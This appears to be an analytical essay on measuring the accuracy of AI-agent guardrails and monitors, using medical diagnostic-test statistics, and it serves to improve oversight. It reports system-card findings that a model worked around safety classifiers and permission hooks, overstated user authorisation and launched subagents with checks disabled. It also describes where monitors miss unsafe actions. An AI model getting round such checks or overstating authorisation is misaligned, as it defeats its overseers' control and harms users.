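Unsafe actions would barely change the share of sessions with a denial. In sessions of 26 reviewed actions, false alarms alone cause at least one denial in 9.9% of sessions. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, the share rises to 11.8%. A company that saw "about 10%" couldn't tell these two situations apart, so the figure doesn't support Anthropic's reading or the opposite reading, that all the denials were mistakes.

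Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, publishes both a per-action and a per-chat rate. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats using Auto-review interrupt the user at least once. If every block interrupted the user and blocks were independent, an average of fewer than two reviewed actions per chat would produce the 7%. Chats could be longer and still give that figure, because many blocks never reach the user. The classifier sends its explanation to the agent, which often finds a safer route. The two percentages therefore differ in what they count (blocks or interruptions) as well as in the unit (actions or chats).

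### Rates that developers have published

In OpenAI's figures for Codex, the denial rate depends heavily on which actions are counted. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use of Codex with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent. The reviewer denied seven, which is about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. OpenAI notes that these ratios vary with the use case, the environment and the sandbox settings.

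The seven denials give an upper limit for unsafe requests among the 720. On OpenAI's synthetic tests of overeager behaviour, the reviewer caught 90.3% of unsafe requests. If it did as well on real ones and all seven denials were correct, about eight requests were unsafe, or 1.1%. There may have been far fewer. When OpenAI sampled requests that users had approved, the reviewer accepted 99.1% of them. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 such requests, about as many as it denied in the illustration. Nearly all the denials could therefore be wrong if users' approvals are a good guide to safety, or nearly all could be right if they are not.

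Anthropic publishes a different kind of figure for its newest models, based on monitoring their use inside the company. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched subagents with permission checks disabled. Together these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also gives fewer than 0.01%, for a slightly different list of behaviours that includes attempts to get round network restrictions.

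These are the closest published figures to a base rate for unsafe agent behaviour in real work, but they include only certain kinds of behaviour and only what the monitoring caught. A careless deletion that auto mode should block might not appear in them. A rate this low per completion can also add up over a session. At exactly 0.01% per completion, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would contain a case, if cases were independent.

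Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a much larger number. Claude graded a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and judged 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible. Irreversible actions are not always unsafe. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which the user may well have asked for. The measure may also miss unsafe actions that change nothing, such as reading a private file without permission.

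With a base rate of 0.8%, 63% of auto mode's blocks would be correct, compared with 2% if the base rate were 0.01%. Both base rates come from the same company and from real use.

| Source | Published rate | Share of what | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, auto mode | 0.4% | employees' safe tool calls | wrong blocks |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex | 1% | actions sent for review | denials |
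| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex | 0.07% | all actions | denials |
| Gomes and McPeak, Cursor | about 4% | actions sent for review | blocks |
| Gomes and McPeak, Cursor | about 7% | chats | interruptions of the user |
| Anthropic, on Gusto | about 10% | sessions | at least one denial |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | under 0.01% | monitored completions | workarounds that monitoring caught |
| Anthropic, public API | 0.8% | tool calls | apparently irreversible actions |

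The base rate in the precision formula is the share of reviewed actions that are unsafe by the guardrail's own definition, and none of these figures measures that. They also don't show which agent is the most dangerous. Cursor's classifier blocks four times the share of reviewed actions that OpenAI's does, but the two companies send different actions to review and apply different policies.

### Why test sets don't supply the base rate

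As with published benchmarks, developers choose the unsafe share of their own test sets. Trębacz and colleagues measured safety on synthetically augmented data because ordinary traffic has too few dangerous cases. Gomes and McPeak likewise generated cases in which an agent might read secrets or touch production data.

Even the part of a test set that comes from real use can have the wrong share of unsafe cases. Cursor's developers started with about 12 hours of internal sessions, cut them down and removed duplicates of common actions, which left 6,122 labelled rows. Removing duplicates saves labelling time, but most repeated actions are harmless, so it also tends to raise the unsafe share. For example, if 10,000 actions included 10 distinct unsafe ones and 9,990 safe ones made up of 2,000 distinct commands, removing duplicates would raise the unsafe share from 0.1% to 0.5%, even though no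 filter had selected for unsafe actions.

In adversarial tests, every case is an attack. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, injected synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories to find weaknesses in auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because the attacks were built to find where the classifier fails and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The miss rate does at least measure how the classifier performs on some set of unsafe cases, but the base rate in Apollo's set gives no information about live traffic.

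Real sessions can mislead in the same way after a filter has selected them. For its August announcement, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to let their data be used. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

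Both percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions the pipeline flagged or what share of harmful ones it caught. With invented values of 1% and 50% for auto mode, the harmful share of all auto mode sessions would be 2.4% × 1% ÷ 50%, or about 0.05%. Comparing the two modes also assumes that the pipeline selects sessions the same way in both. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions there would fall even if auto mode were no safer.

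### Estimating the base rate

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to label a random sample of actions from live traffic, drawn before any filter. Because unsafe actions are rare, the sample must be large. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. If a team finds no unsafe actions among n, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the base rate is below about 3 ÷ n, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 labelled actions with none unsafe. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about half its value would take roughly 16 unsafe actions, and therefore 160,000 labels.

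A model can do the labelling at that scale, as in Anthropic's study of its public API, but its mistakes then become a bigger problem than sampling error. With almost a million tool calls, the sampling error in the 0.8% figure is only about 0.02 percentage points. But if the grader wrongly marked 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, the true share would be only about 0.3%. Anthropic checked its grader against internal data where it could, but it couldn't inspect the underlying customer data by hand because of privacy limits. It also couldn't separate real use from security tests, and believes many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations.

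Incident logs take less labour. Anthropic keeps one for agents' misbehaviour, which includes an agent uploading an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of actions gives a lower limit on the base rate, because a log contains only what somebody noticed. If Anthropic's 52 overeager actions had come from five million tool calls, the rate would be about 1 in 100,000. If people had noticed only 13.6% of such actions, which is the share of dangerous commands that the paid testers refused, the true rate would be about 1 in 13,000. Anthropic hasn't published the number of calls, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

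A third method works backwards from the share of actions flagged, s, using the recall t and the false positive rate f. Epidemiologists use it to correct the results of imperfect medical tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

base rate = (s − f) ÷ (t − f)

If auto mode blocked 0.5% of a company's reviewed actions, the estimated base rate would be (0.5 − 0.4) ÷ (83 − 0.4), or 0.12%. But this estimate depends on the small difference between the block rate and the false positive rate. With a false positive rate of 0.3%, the estimate doubles to 0.24%, and with 0.5% it drops to zero. All three false positive rates are consistent with Anthropic's 40 blocks in 10,000. The method works well when unsafe cases are common, but for a coding agent they are usually rarer than false alarms, which makes the estimate unreliable.

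Labelling the blocked actions avoids the subtraction, because the estimate no longer depends on the false positive rate. If a team checks all 483 blocks among 100,000 actions and finds that 83 were correct, it can divide 83 by the recall of 83% and estimate 100 unsafe actions, or 1 in 1,000. With the recall interval from the 52 overeager actions, the estimate ranges from about 92 to 118. That range is far narrower than the one from the corrected flag count, and it takes only 483 labels. However, the estimate is only as accurate as the recall figure. If auto mode caught half of the unsafe actions in that team's traffic rather than 83%, the same 83 correct blocks would mean 166 unsafe actions, and the team could find this out only by labelling a random sample of the unblocked actions.

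## Whether a second reviewer's error rates hold on filtered cases

Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode's full pipeline come from running both stages together. Developers often have only separate figures for each stage, measured on unfiltered cases, and multiply them to predict how the two stages will perform together. In the running example, each stage has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, so multiplication gives 81 correct blocks and 99 false alarms in 10,000 actions, or 45% precision.

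Multiplying the rates is valid only if the two stages err independently among safe actions and among unsafe actions, which statisticians call conditional independence. For example, the second stage must be no more likely to wrongly flag a safe action that the first stage flagged than any other safe action. Without conditional independence, the second test's error rates depend on the first test's result, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains for medical tests.

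Filtering usually raises the second stage's false positive rate, because the safe actions that reach it are the ones that looked unsafe to the first. Suppose a fifth of the 9,900 safe actions look risky, such as deletions and uploads that the user did ask for. Each stage flags a random half of these 1,980 actions and none of the other safe ones. On all 9,900 safe actions, each stage would flag 990, a false positive rate of 10%. But all 990 safe actions in the second stage's queue look risky, so it flags half of them, or 495. If it still catches 81 of the 90 unsafe actions in the queue, the pair's precision is 81 ÷ 576, or 14%.

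On the actions the first stage flags, the second stage has a false positive rate of 50% and a likelihood ratio of 1.8, down from 9 on unfiltered actions. Testing the second stage alone on all 10,000 actions would not have revealed this drop in performance. It would have flagged the same 495 safe actions, plus another 495 of the 8,910 safe actions that the first stage cleared, for an overall false positive rate of 10%.

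### How much dependence matters

For two tests in series, where a case counts as positive only if both tests flag it, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a paper on a disease of sheep, gives the general formula:

combined rate = (rate of test 1 × rate of test 2) + covariance

The covariance measures how much more often the tests agree than they would by chance. It has one value for unsafe cases and another for safe ones. In the example above, the combined false positive rate of 5% is the 1% from multiplication plus a covariance of 4%. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 between the two stages' decisions on safe actions.

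Developers rarely know the correlation. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls independence the simplest assumption and positive correlation the more plausible one, and recommends trying a range of values when there are no data. The next table shows results for a range of correlations in the running example, assuming the same correlation for safe and unsafe actions.

| Correlation | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked | Stage 2's false positive rate on its queue | Precision of the pair |
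|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 99 | 10% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 83 | 277 | 28% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 545 | 55% | 14% |
| 1 | 90 | 990 | 100% | 8.3% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 halves precision. At a correlation of 1, the second stage only repeats the first stage's decisions.

Recall changes much less. Each stage misses 10 of the 100 unsafe actions. The pair catches 90 if both stages miss the same 10 and 80 if they miss entirely different ones, so the combined recall must be between 80% and 90%. The combined false positive rate can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, so precision can range from 7.5% to 100%. A developer who multiplies the stages' rates will get recall roughly right but could be badly wrong about precision.

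Both stages must flag an action to block it here, so an action that either stage misses goes ahead, and shared misses do no extra harm. Shared misses do more harm in a system where either stage can block an action, because the combined recall is 99% if the errors are independent but only 90% if both stages miss the same actions.

The difference between the two error rates grows with the number of stages. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) gives the example of a face detector with 15 stages, each of which must keep at least 99.5% of the faces and pass on at most half of everything else. Multiplying the rates across stages gives an overall recall of about 93% and a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. If 99.5% and 50% were each stage's rates on unfiltered images, recall could not fall below 92.5%, however the stages' errors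 depended on each other, but the false positive rate could be as high as 50%.

Multiplying the stages' rates gives the correct overall rate, even if their errors are not independent, as long as each stage's rates are measured on the cases that the earlier stages passed on. Builders of multi-stage detectors commonly train each stage on the mistakes of the one before, as *Decoupled Classification Refinement* (2018) notes. A guardrail developer could train the second stage on safe actions that the first stage flagged, and that stage might even do better on those than on safe actions in general.

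Tests can also disagree more often than they would by chance. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* mentions PCR and antibody tests for COVID-19. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then the infection may have cleared and the PCR test is likely to be negative. According to the paper, researchers usually assume independence anyway, partly to simplify the mathematics and partly because manufacturers typically don't report dependencies between tests.

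### Spectrum effects in medicine

A medical test's accuracy depends on which patients take it. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test can look better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease if a study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. They thought a broader range of patients, along with independent diagnosis, might have prevented the early optimism about two tests that later disappointed doctors. One of these measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood associated with some cancers.

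Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's error rates can change with the group tested. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as a blood glucose level for diabetes. Every measurement has some error, which is most likely to put a person on the wrong side of the cut-off when their true value is close to it. A test's error rates therefore depend on what share of the people tested are near the cut-off.

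One of their examples is a hypothetical doctor who wants to test patients for bacterial infections, which about 10% of them have. One study of the test compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending an orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% recall and a 3% false positive rate. Another study tested the general population and found 72% recall and an 8% false positive rate. With the first study's rates, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection, but with the second study's rates it means only 50%. Both calculations use the correct base rate, so adjusting for the base rate alone would not fix an error caused by using the wrong study's rates.

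The same problem affects converting a guardrail's precision from a benchmark to live traffic. A benchmark that contrasts blatant sabotage with ordinary file edits resembles the study that used two clinics. Authorisation also varies by degree, from a direct order to delete a named branch, to a request to "clean up", to no request at all. A guardrail is most likely to misclassify actions in the middle of this range.

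A filter changes the mix of cases much as a family doctor does by testing only patients with symptoms. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, a test designed to screen the whole population will have higher recall among those patients, but also a higher false positive rate. One of their simulations varied how common a disease was by moving the whole population toward or away from the cut-off, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

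*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of this pattern from 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests. It divides the studies in each meta-analysis into four groups by how common the disease was. In the group with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times those in the lowest group, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times those in the lowest group. For a test with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, those ratios would raise recall to about 93% and the false positive rate to about 19%, so the likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to about 4.9.

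Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence may be a proxy for severity rather than the cause of the change itself, and they mention imperfect reference tests as another possible cause. Smaller earlier analyses also found more false positives at higher prevalence but no consistent pattern for recall. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in false positives, which matter most to a second-stage reviewer's precision, than for a change in recall.

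### The second stage of auto mode

Anthropic doesn't report how auto mode's second stage performs on filtered cases, but dividing the full pipeline's block rates by stage 1's flag rates gives the answer. Among the cases that stage 1 flags, stage 2's rates are:

- share of safe cases it blocks = 0.4 ÷ 8.5 = 4.7%
- share of unsafe cases (the real overeager actions) it blocks = 83 ÷ 93.4 = 89%

For the synthetic exfiltration attempts, stage 2 blocks 94.3 ÷ 98.2, or 96%, of those that stage 1 flagged.

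We can't tell from these rates whether the two stages err independently. If they did, stage 2 would block 4.7% of the safe calls that stage 1 cleared, the same share it blocks of those that stage 1 flagged. But the deployed pipeline never sends stage 2 the cleared calls, and Anthropic has published no results for stage 2 on its own. If stage 2 ran on every call, it would block at least the 0.4% of safe calls that the pipeline blocks now, and it might also block any number of the 91.5% that stage 1 cleared. Its false positive rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.4% to 91.9%. Stage 2's recall on the overeager actions has a narrower possible range, 83% to 89.6%, because stage 1 cleared so few of them.

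Strong dependence seems likely because the two stages differ only in their final instruction. Stage 1 errs on the side of blocking, so we expect it to flag almost everything that stage 2 would block after careful reasoning. If so, stage 2's false positive rate would be close to 0.4% on unfiltered calls and about twelve times as high on flagged calls. A developer who multiplied 8.5% by 0.4% would then expect three or four wrong blocks in 10,000 calls, but the pipeline made about 40.

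Anthropic could test this with little compute by running stage 2 on 1,000 safe calls that stage 1 had cleared. Stage 2 should block about 47 of them if the two stages' errors are independent, and none if they are completely dependent. The result would matter to anyone who wants to use stage 2 behind a different filter, because the 4.7% rate applies only to the calls that this stage 1 selects.

### Constitutional classifiers

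*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of Anthropic's guardrails against jailbreaks. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output, and either could block an exchange. The guarded model refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts held out for testing, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

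Anthropic later summarised the same test as a fall in the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that had got past the model's own safety training. This is another error rate on filtered cases, because the model's training filters the attacks first. The result doesn't show how often the classifiers would have caught the attacks that the model refused on its own.

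The later two-stage version, which escalates about 10% of traffic, allows a rough check of whether the stages flag cases independently. Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If the stages were independent, both would flag about a tenth of that, or 0.01%. On production traffic, the system refused 0.036%, more than three times as much.

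WildChat may differ from production traffic, but another comparison suggests even stronger dependence. An earlier guardrail with a single classifier, set to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, refused 0.038% of production traffic. If the new second stage would also refuse about 0.038% on its own, the two stages together would refuse 0.0038% if they were independent, roughly a tenth of the observed rate. The tenth of traffic that the first stage escalated would then contain nearly everything the second stage would refuse. This comparison isn't exact either, because the two guardrails use classifiers built on different models.

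In the final system, a probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refuses 0.05%. The decision on an escalated exchange combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with a separate classifier's score, weighted 0.45. Because the probe's score counts again in this decision, a harmless exchange that the probe scored very high is harder to clear.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different classifiers ranked a set of jailbreak attempts. The probe's rankings matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' rankings matched each other. They conclude that the probe picks up different signals, which would explain why combining it with a classifier caught more attacks than combining two classifiers. But the comparison used only jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same harmless exchanges.

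| Guardrail | Cases counted | Sent to stage 2 | Blocked in the end | Share of stage 2's cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | safe tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| Constitutional classifiers, two-stage version | production traffic | about 10% | 0.036% | 0.4% |
| Constitutional classifiers, final version | production traffic | about 5.5% | 0.05% | 0.9% |

If a first stage escalates more traffic that is obviously harmless, the second stage blocks a smaller share of what it receives, even if the same exchanges end up refused. The last column therefore doesn't rank the second stages by accuracy.

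### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring dependence directly requires two reviewers' decisions on the same cases. Anthropic published enough figures from its experiment with 1,053 paid testers to measure the dependence between people and auto mode. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Anthropic changed only the prompt's text, so the dangerous command never ran.

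Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed only six that a tester refused. With the totals of 143 refusals and 937 blocks, these figures fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 95.8% of the commands that testers refused (137 of 143) and 87.9% of those they approved (800 of 910). If the errors had been independent, both shares would have been close to auto mode's overall block rate of 89%. Instead, each reviewer was more likely to miss a command that the other had missed. The correlation was only about 0.09, but it could not have exceeded 0.14 with such unequal catch rates.

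The overlap has a larger effect on how many dangerous commands a person catches when they review only what auto mode allows. Testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed, or 5.2% (95% interval 2% to 11%). If their refusals had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. If either reviewer could stop a command, adding the testers would raise the number caught from 937 to 943, instead of to about 953.

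Testers also became less careful as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat, so session length can't explain why the errors overlapped. It's more likely that some commands were easier than others for both people and the classifier to recognize as dangerous.

The decline suggests that filtering could lower a person's error rate by reducing the number of prompts they review. If a filter cut a session from 100 prompts to ten, the reviewer might still be about as alert as at the start. The experiment didn't test this, and the decline may have come partly from time spent working rather than the number of prompts.

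The experiment also did not test people who know that a filter has flagged a command, because the dangerous prompts appeared unmarked among routine ones. If people reviewed auto mode's blocks and overrode them as freely as these testers approved commands, they would let through 800 of the 937. Research on rare targets suggests that reviewers who expected trouble would probably be more careful.

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real overeager actions look like reasonable steps towards what the user wants. Auto mode's 89% in this study may therefore be too high for subtler cases, and its 83% on real overeager actions is consistent with this.

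The amount of overlap is also uncertain. If all 1,053 pairs of decisions were independent of one another, chance would produce an association this strong less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If a handful of commands accounted for most of auto mode's 116 misses, the overlap could be specific to those commands.

The table includes only dangerous commands, and for those, dependence between the two stages' errors has a limited effect on a two-stage guardrail. To find out how much a human reviewer would improve the precision of auto mode's blocks, Anthropic would need to show people safe commands that the classifier had blocked and count how many they also refused.

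## What the unreviewed cases hide

Among the flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic takes this as a sign that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions, but someone choosing between the modes needs to know how often harm occurs across all sessions.

### From flagged sessions to all sessions

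The overall rate has two parts:

harmful share of all sessions = (share flagged × harmful share of flagged) + (share unflagged × harmful share of unflagged)

Anthropic didn't publish the flag rates, so the next table uses invented rates and 100,000 sessions in each mode to show how much the flag rates matter.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode, same flag rate | Auto mode, flagged 2.6 times as often |
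|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (assumed) | 1% | 1% | 2.6% |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Harmful share of flagged | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Harmful flagged sessions | 63 | 24 | 62 |

If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, the two modes would have the same amount of flagged harm per session. Harm in unflagged sessions could also close the gap. With a 1% flag rate in both modes, manual approval has 39 more harmful flagged sessions than auto mode. An extra 39 harmful sessions among auto mode's 99,000 unflagged sessions, only 0.04% of them, would offset that difference.

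There are reasons to expect different flag rates. Anthropic says auto mode lets Claude work alone for longer, and a longer session has more actions that could trigger a flag. It also gives Claude more chances to do harm, so even if harm per session were equal, harm per action could be lower in auto mode. Auto mode wasn't yet the default in May and June, so the people who used it may have been doing different work from those who approved each step.

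In Anthropic's favour, the gap held at every severity level it tested. The model that re-graded the sessions scored harm from 0, for something like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for company-wide and irreversible harm such as leaking all of a company's source code. The 6.3% and 2.4% figures count harm scored 7 or above, which includes deleting rows from a production database. The gap therefore doesn't come from a lucky choice of threshold, but it could still come from a difference in flag rates, because extra flags on harmless sessions would lower auto mode's share by the same factor at every level.

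Anthropic's experiment with paid testers avoids this problem because people and auto mode judged the same commands, and auto mode also did better there. To address the problem in the real sessions, Anthropic would need to publish the flag rates and grade a random sample of unflagged sessions in each mode.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. A doctor can rarely justify an invasive procedure for a patient whose first test was clear, so studies of a test often lack a diagnosis for most of the people who tested negative. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a scan for the spread of oesophageal cancer. Surgeons can take tissue from a hotspot on the scan, but without a hotspot they don't know where to take it from.

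Verification bias is the error that comes from checking only, or mainly, the flagged cases against the truth. *Classifier performance estimation with unbalanced, partially labeled data* describes the extreme form in automated detection, where an operator investigates only cases that score above a threshold and so never sees the ones the detector missed.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) works through data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them also had an angiogram, an invasive examination that shows whether an artery is narrowed.

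| | Artery disease | No artery disease | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scan positive** | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| **Scan negative** | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Doctors checked 30% of the patients with a positive scan and 3.5% of those with a negative one. Among the checked patients, the scan found 195 of 200 cases of disease, a recall of 97.5%. It also came back positive for 232 of the 271 checked patients without the disease, a false positive rate of 86%.

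The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that unchecked patients have artery disease at the same rate as checked patients with the same scan result. Of the 44 checked patients with a negative scan, 5 (11.4%) had the disease. Applying that rate to all 1,265 negative scans gives about 144 missed cases. Among checked patients with a positive scan, the rate was 45.7%, which gives about 650 detected cases when applied to all 1,423 positive scans. The corrected recall is 650 of 794 cases, or 81.9%, and the same method gives a false positive rate of 41%.

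Precision stays at 45.7% after the correction because it depends only on the patients with a positive scan. The base rate falls from 42% among the checked patients to about 30% among all patients, so the scan's enrichment factor rises from 1.08 to 1.55. Verification bias had made the scan's recall look better than it was, and its false positive rate and enrichment look worse.

### When the reason for checking matters

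The correction works only if a patient's chance of being checked depends on the scan result alone. But doctors also consider age, symptoms and history when deciding whom to check. When Arifin and Yusof adjusted for whether patients were 60 or older, the recall estimate rose from 81.9% to 84.0%. Researchers can adjust for reasons they recorded, but as de Groot and colleagues point out, they can't use the data at hand to test whether unrecorded reasons also mattered.

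With guardrails, the unrecorded reason for reviewing an action is often that someone noticed something wrong. Suppose reviewers in the running example check 10% of the safe unflagged actions, but complaints lead them to check half of the 10 unsafe ones. They label 896 unflagged actions and find 5 unsafe. From this, the Begg and Greenes correction estimates about 50 missed unsafe actions and therefore a recall of 64%, although the true recall is 90%.

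A statistician named Zhou extended the correction to cases like this. His version requires knowing how many times as likely an unsafe case is to be checked as a safe one, which is 5 here. Researchers rarely know that ratio, so they usually try a range of values. With ratios from 1 to 5, recall in this example could be anywhere from 64% to 90%.

A related error comes from checking the two groups in different ways. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were supposed to get an X-ray, while those who passed got a phone call seven to ten days later. The researchers counted patients who passed as free of significant fractures unless their answers on the phone led to a recall. But 181 patients who had passed were X-rayed against the protocol. Correcting the estimate with their results brought the share of passing patients without a fracture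 below the 97% that the researchers wanted.

A guardrail team makes the same mistake if it has experts examine every flagged action but counts an unflagged action as safe unless the user complains. Users' approvals aren't much better as labels. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suspects that many do so by reflex.

### When one product supplies the labels

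Some benchmarks label every case but take all the labels from a single detector. Superagent's *Frontier models miss 57% of threats in agent context* tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 485 items that a coding agent might load, such as software packages, web pages and skill files (instructions that teach an agent a task). The model received each item's content and a security-focused prompt, and judged whether the item was safe or dangerous. Superagent counted a judgment as correct if it matched the verdict of its own scanner, brin.

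| | Model flagged | Model did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **brin flagged** | 79 | 106 | 185 |
| **brin did not flag** | 4 | 296 | 300 |

The 57% in the title is 106 ÷ 185. The benchmark treats brin's verdicts as correct, so brin has perfect recall and no false alarms, and every disagreement counts against the model. A dangerous package that brin missed would count among the four "false positives" if the model caught it, and among the 296 correct answers if the model missed it too. Superagent acknowledges this and says what both systems miss is "invisible by design".

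False alarms from brin would also distort the result. If 37 of its 185 flags were wrong and the model had correctly cleared all 37, the model would have missed 69 of 148 real threats, or 47%.

Many of the 106 misses are probably real, since brin uses information that the model didn't have, such as a domain's reputation or the age of an account. For example, the model missed all 22 items on a blocklist but only 22% of the dangerous skill files, where the malicious instructions are in the text. The benchmark therefore shows that content alone is often not enough to reproduce brin's verdicts. To estimate how many threats each system misses, someone would need to label the items independently of both, including a sample of the 296 that neither flagged.

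### Weighting a sample of unflagged cases

A team can satisfy the assumption behind the Begg and Greenes correction by choosing at random which unflagged cases to check. In the running example, reviewers label all 1,080 flagged actions and a random tenth of the 8,920 unflagged ones. They find 90 unsafe actions among the flagged ones. Suppose they also find one among the 892 unflagged actions they check.

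Pooling the 1,972 labels without weights would overrepresent flagged actions, which are more than half of the labels but only 10.8% of all actions. Each sampled unflagged action represents ten unflagged actions, so it should have a weight of ten. Arifin and Yusof list this method as inverse probability weighting, because the weight is one divided by the action's chance of being checked.

| Measure | Pooled labels | Weighted labels |
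|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 91 of 1,972 | 100 of 10,000 |
| Recall | 98.9% | 90% |
| Base rate | 4.6% | 1% |
| False positive rate | 53% | 10% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Enrichment factor | 1.8 | 8.3 |

Based on the pooled labels, the filter appears to catch almost every unsafe action and flag half of all safe ones. A developer who believed this might raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, and so further reduce recall that is already lower than it appears. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of a cancer scan whose recall falls from 91% to 57% after correction, while the share of healthy patients it clears rises from 58% to 91%.

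### How many labels certainty takes

The recall estimate depends heavily on how many unsafe actions the sample happens to contain. If 10 of the 8,920 unflagged actions are unsafe, a random tenth will contain none of them about 35% of the time, and the estimated recall will then be 100%. With two in the sample, the estimate is 82%, and with three it is 75%. The one unsafe action found among the 892 sampled gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 62% to 99%.

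Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in simulations. They created 5,000 patients for whom a test had an AUC of 0.750. AUC measures how well a test ranks sick patients above healthy ones, and 0.5 is chance. They then kept only about 10% of the diagnoses, mainly those of patients with high test results, and applied the correction. Five repetitions on the same patients gave corrected values from 0.550 to 0.852. The average over 2,000 simulations was 0.758, so the correction removed nearly all the bias, but individual results still varied widely.

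A published study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected recall of 100%. The researchers checked 122 of 435 women and found no missed cases. Finding one would have reduced the corrected recall to 70%.

A sample with no unsafe cases therefore needs an upper limit as well as an estimate. The next table applies the 3 ÷ n rule, used earlier for base rates, to the running example's unflagged actions. It treats the 90 flagged unsafe actions as known.

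| Unflagged actions checked, none unsafe | Highest plausible unsafe share | Unsafe actions possibly missed | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 268 | 25% |
| 300 | 1% | 89 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 | 77% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 91% |

The filter could still be missing half of the unsafe actions even after 300 clean labels, because one percent of a large group is a lot of cases compared with the 90 that the filter caught.

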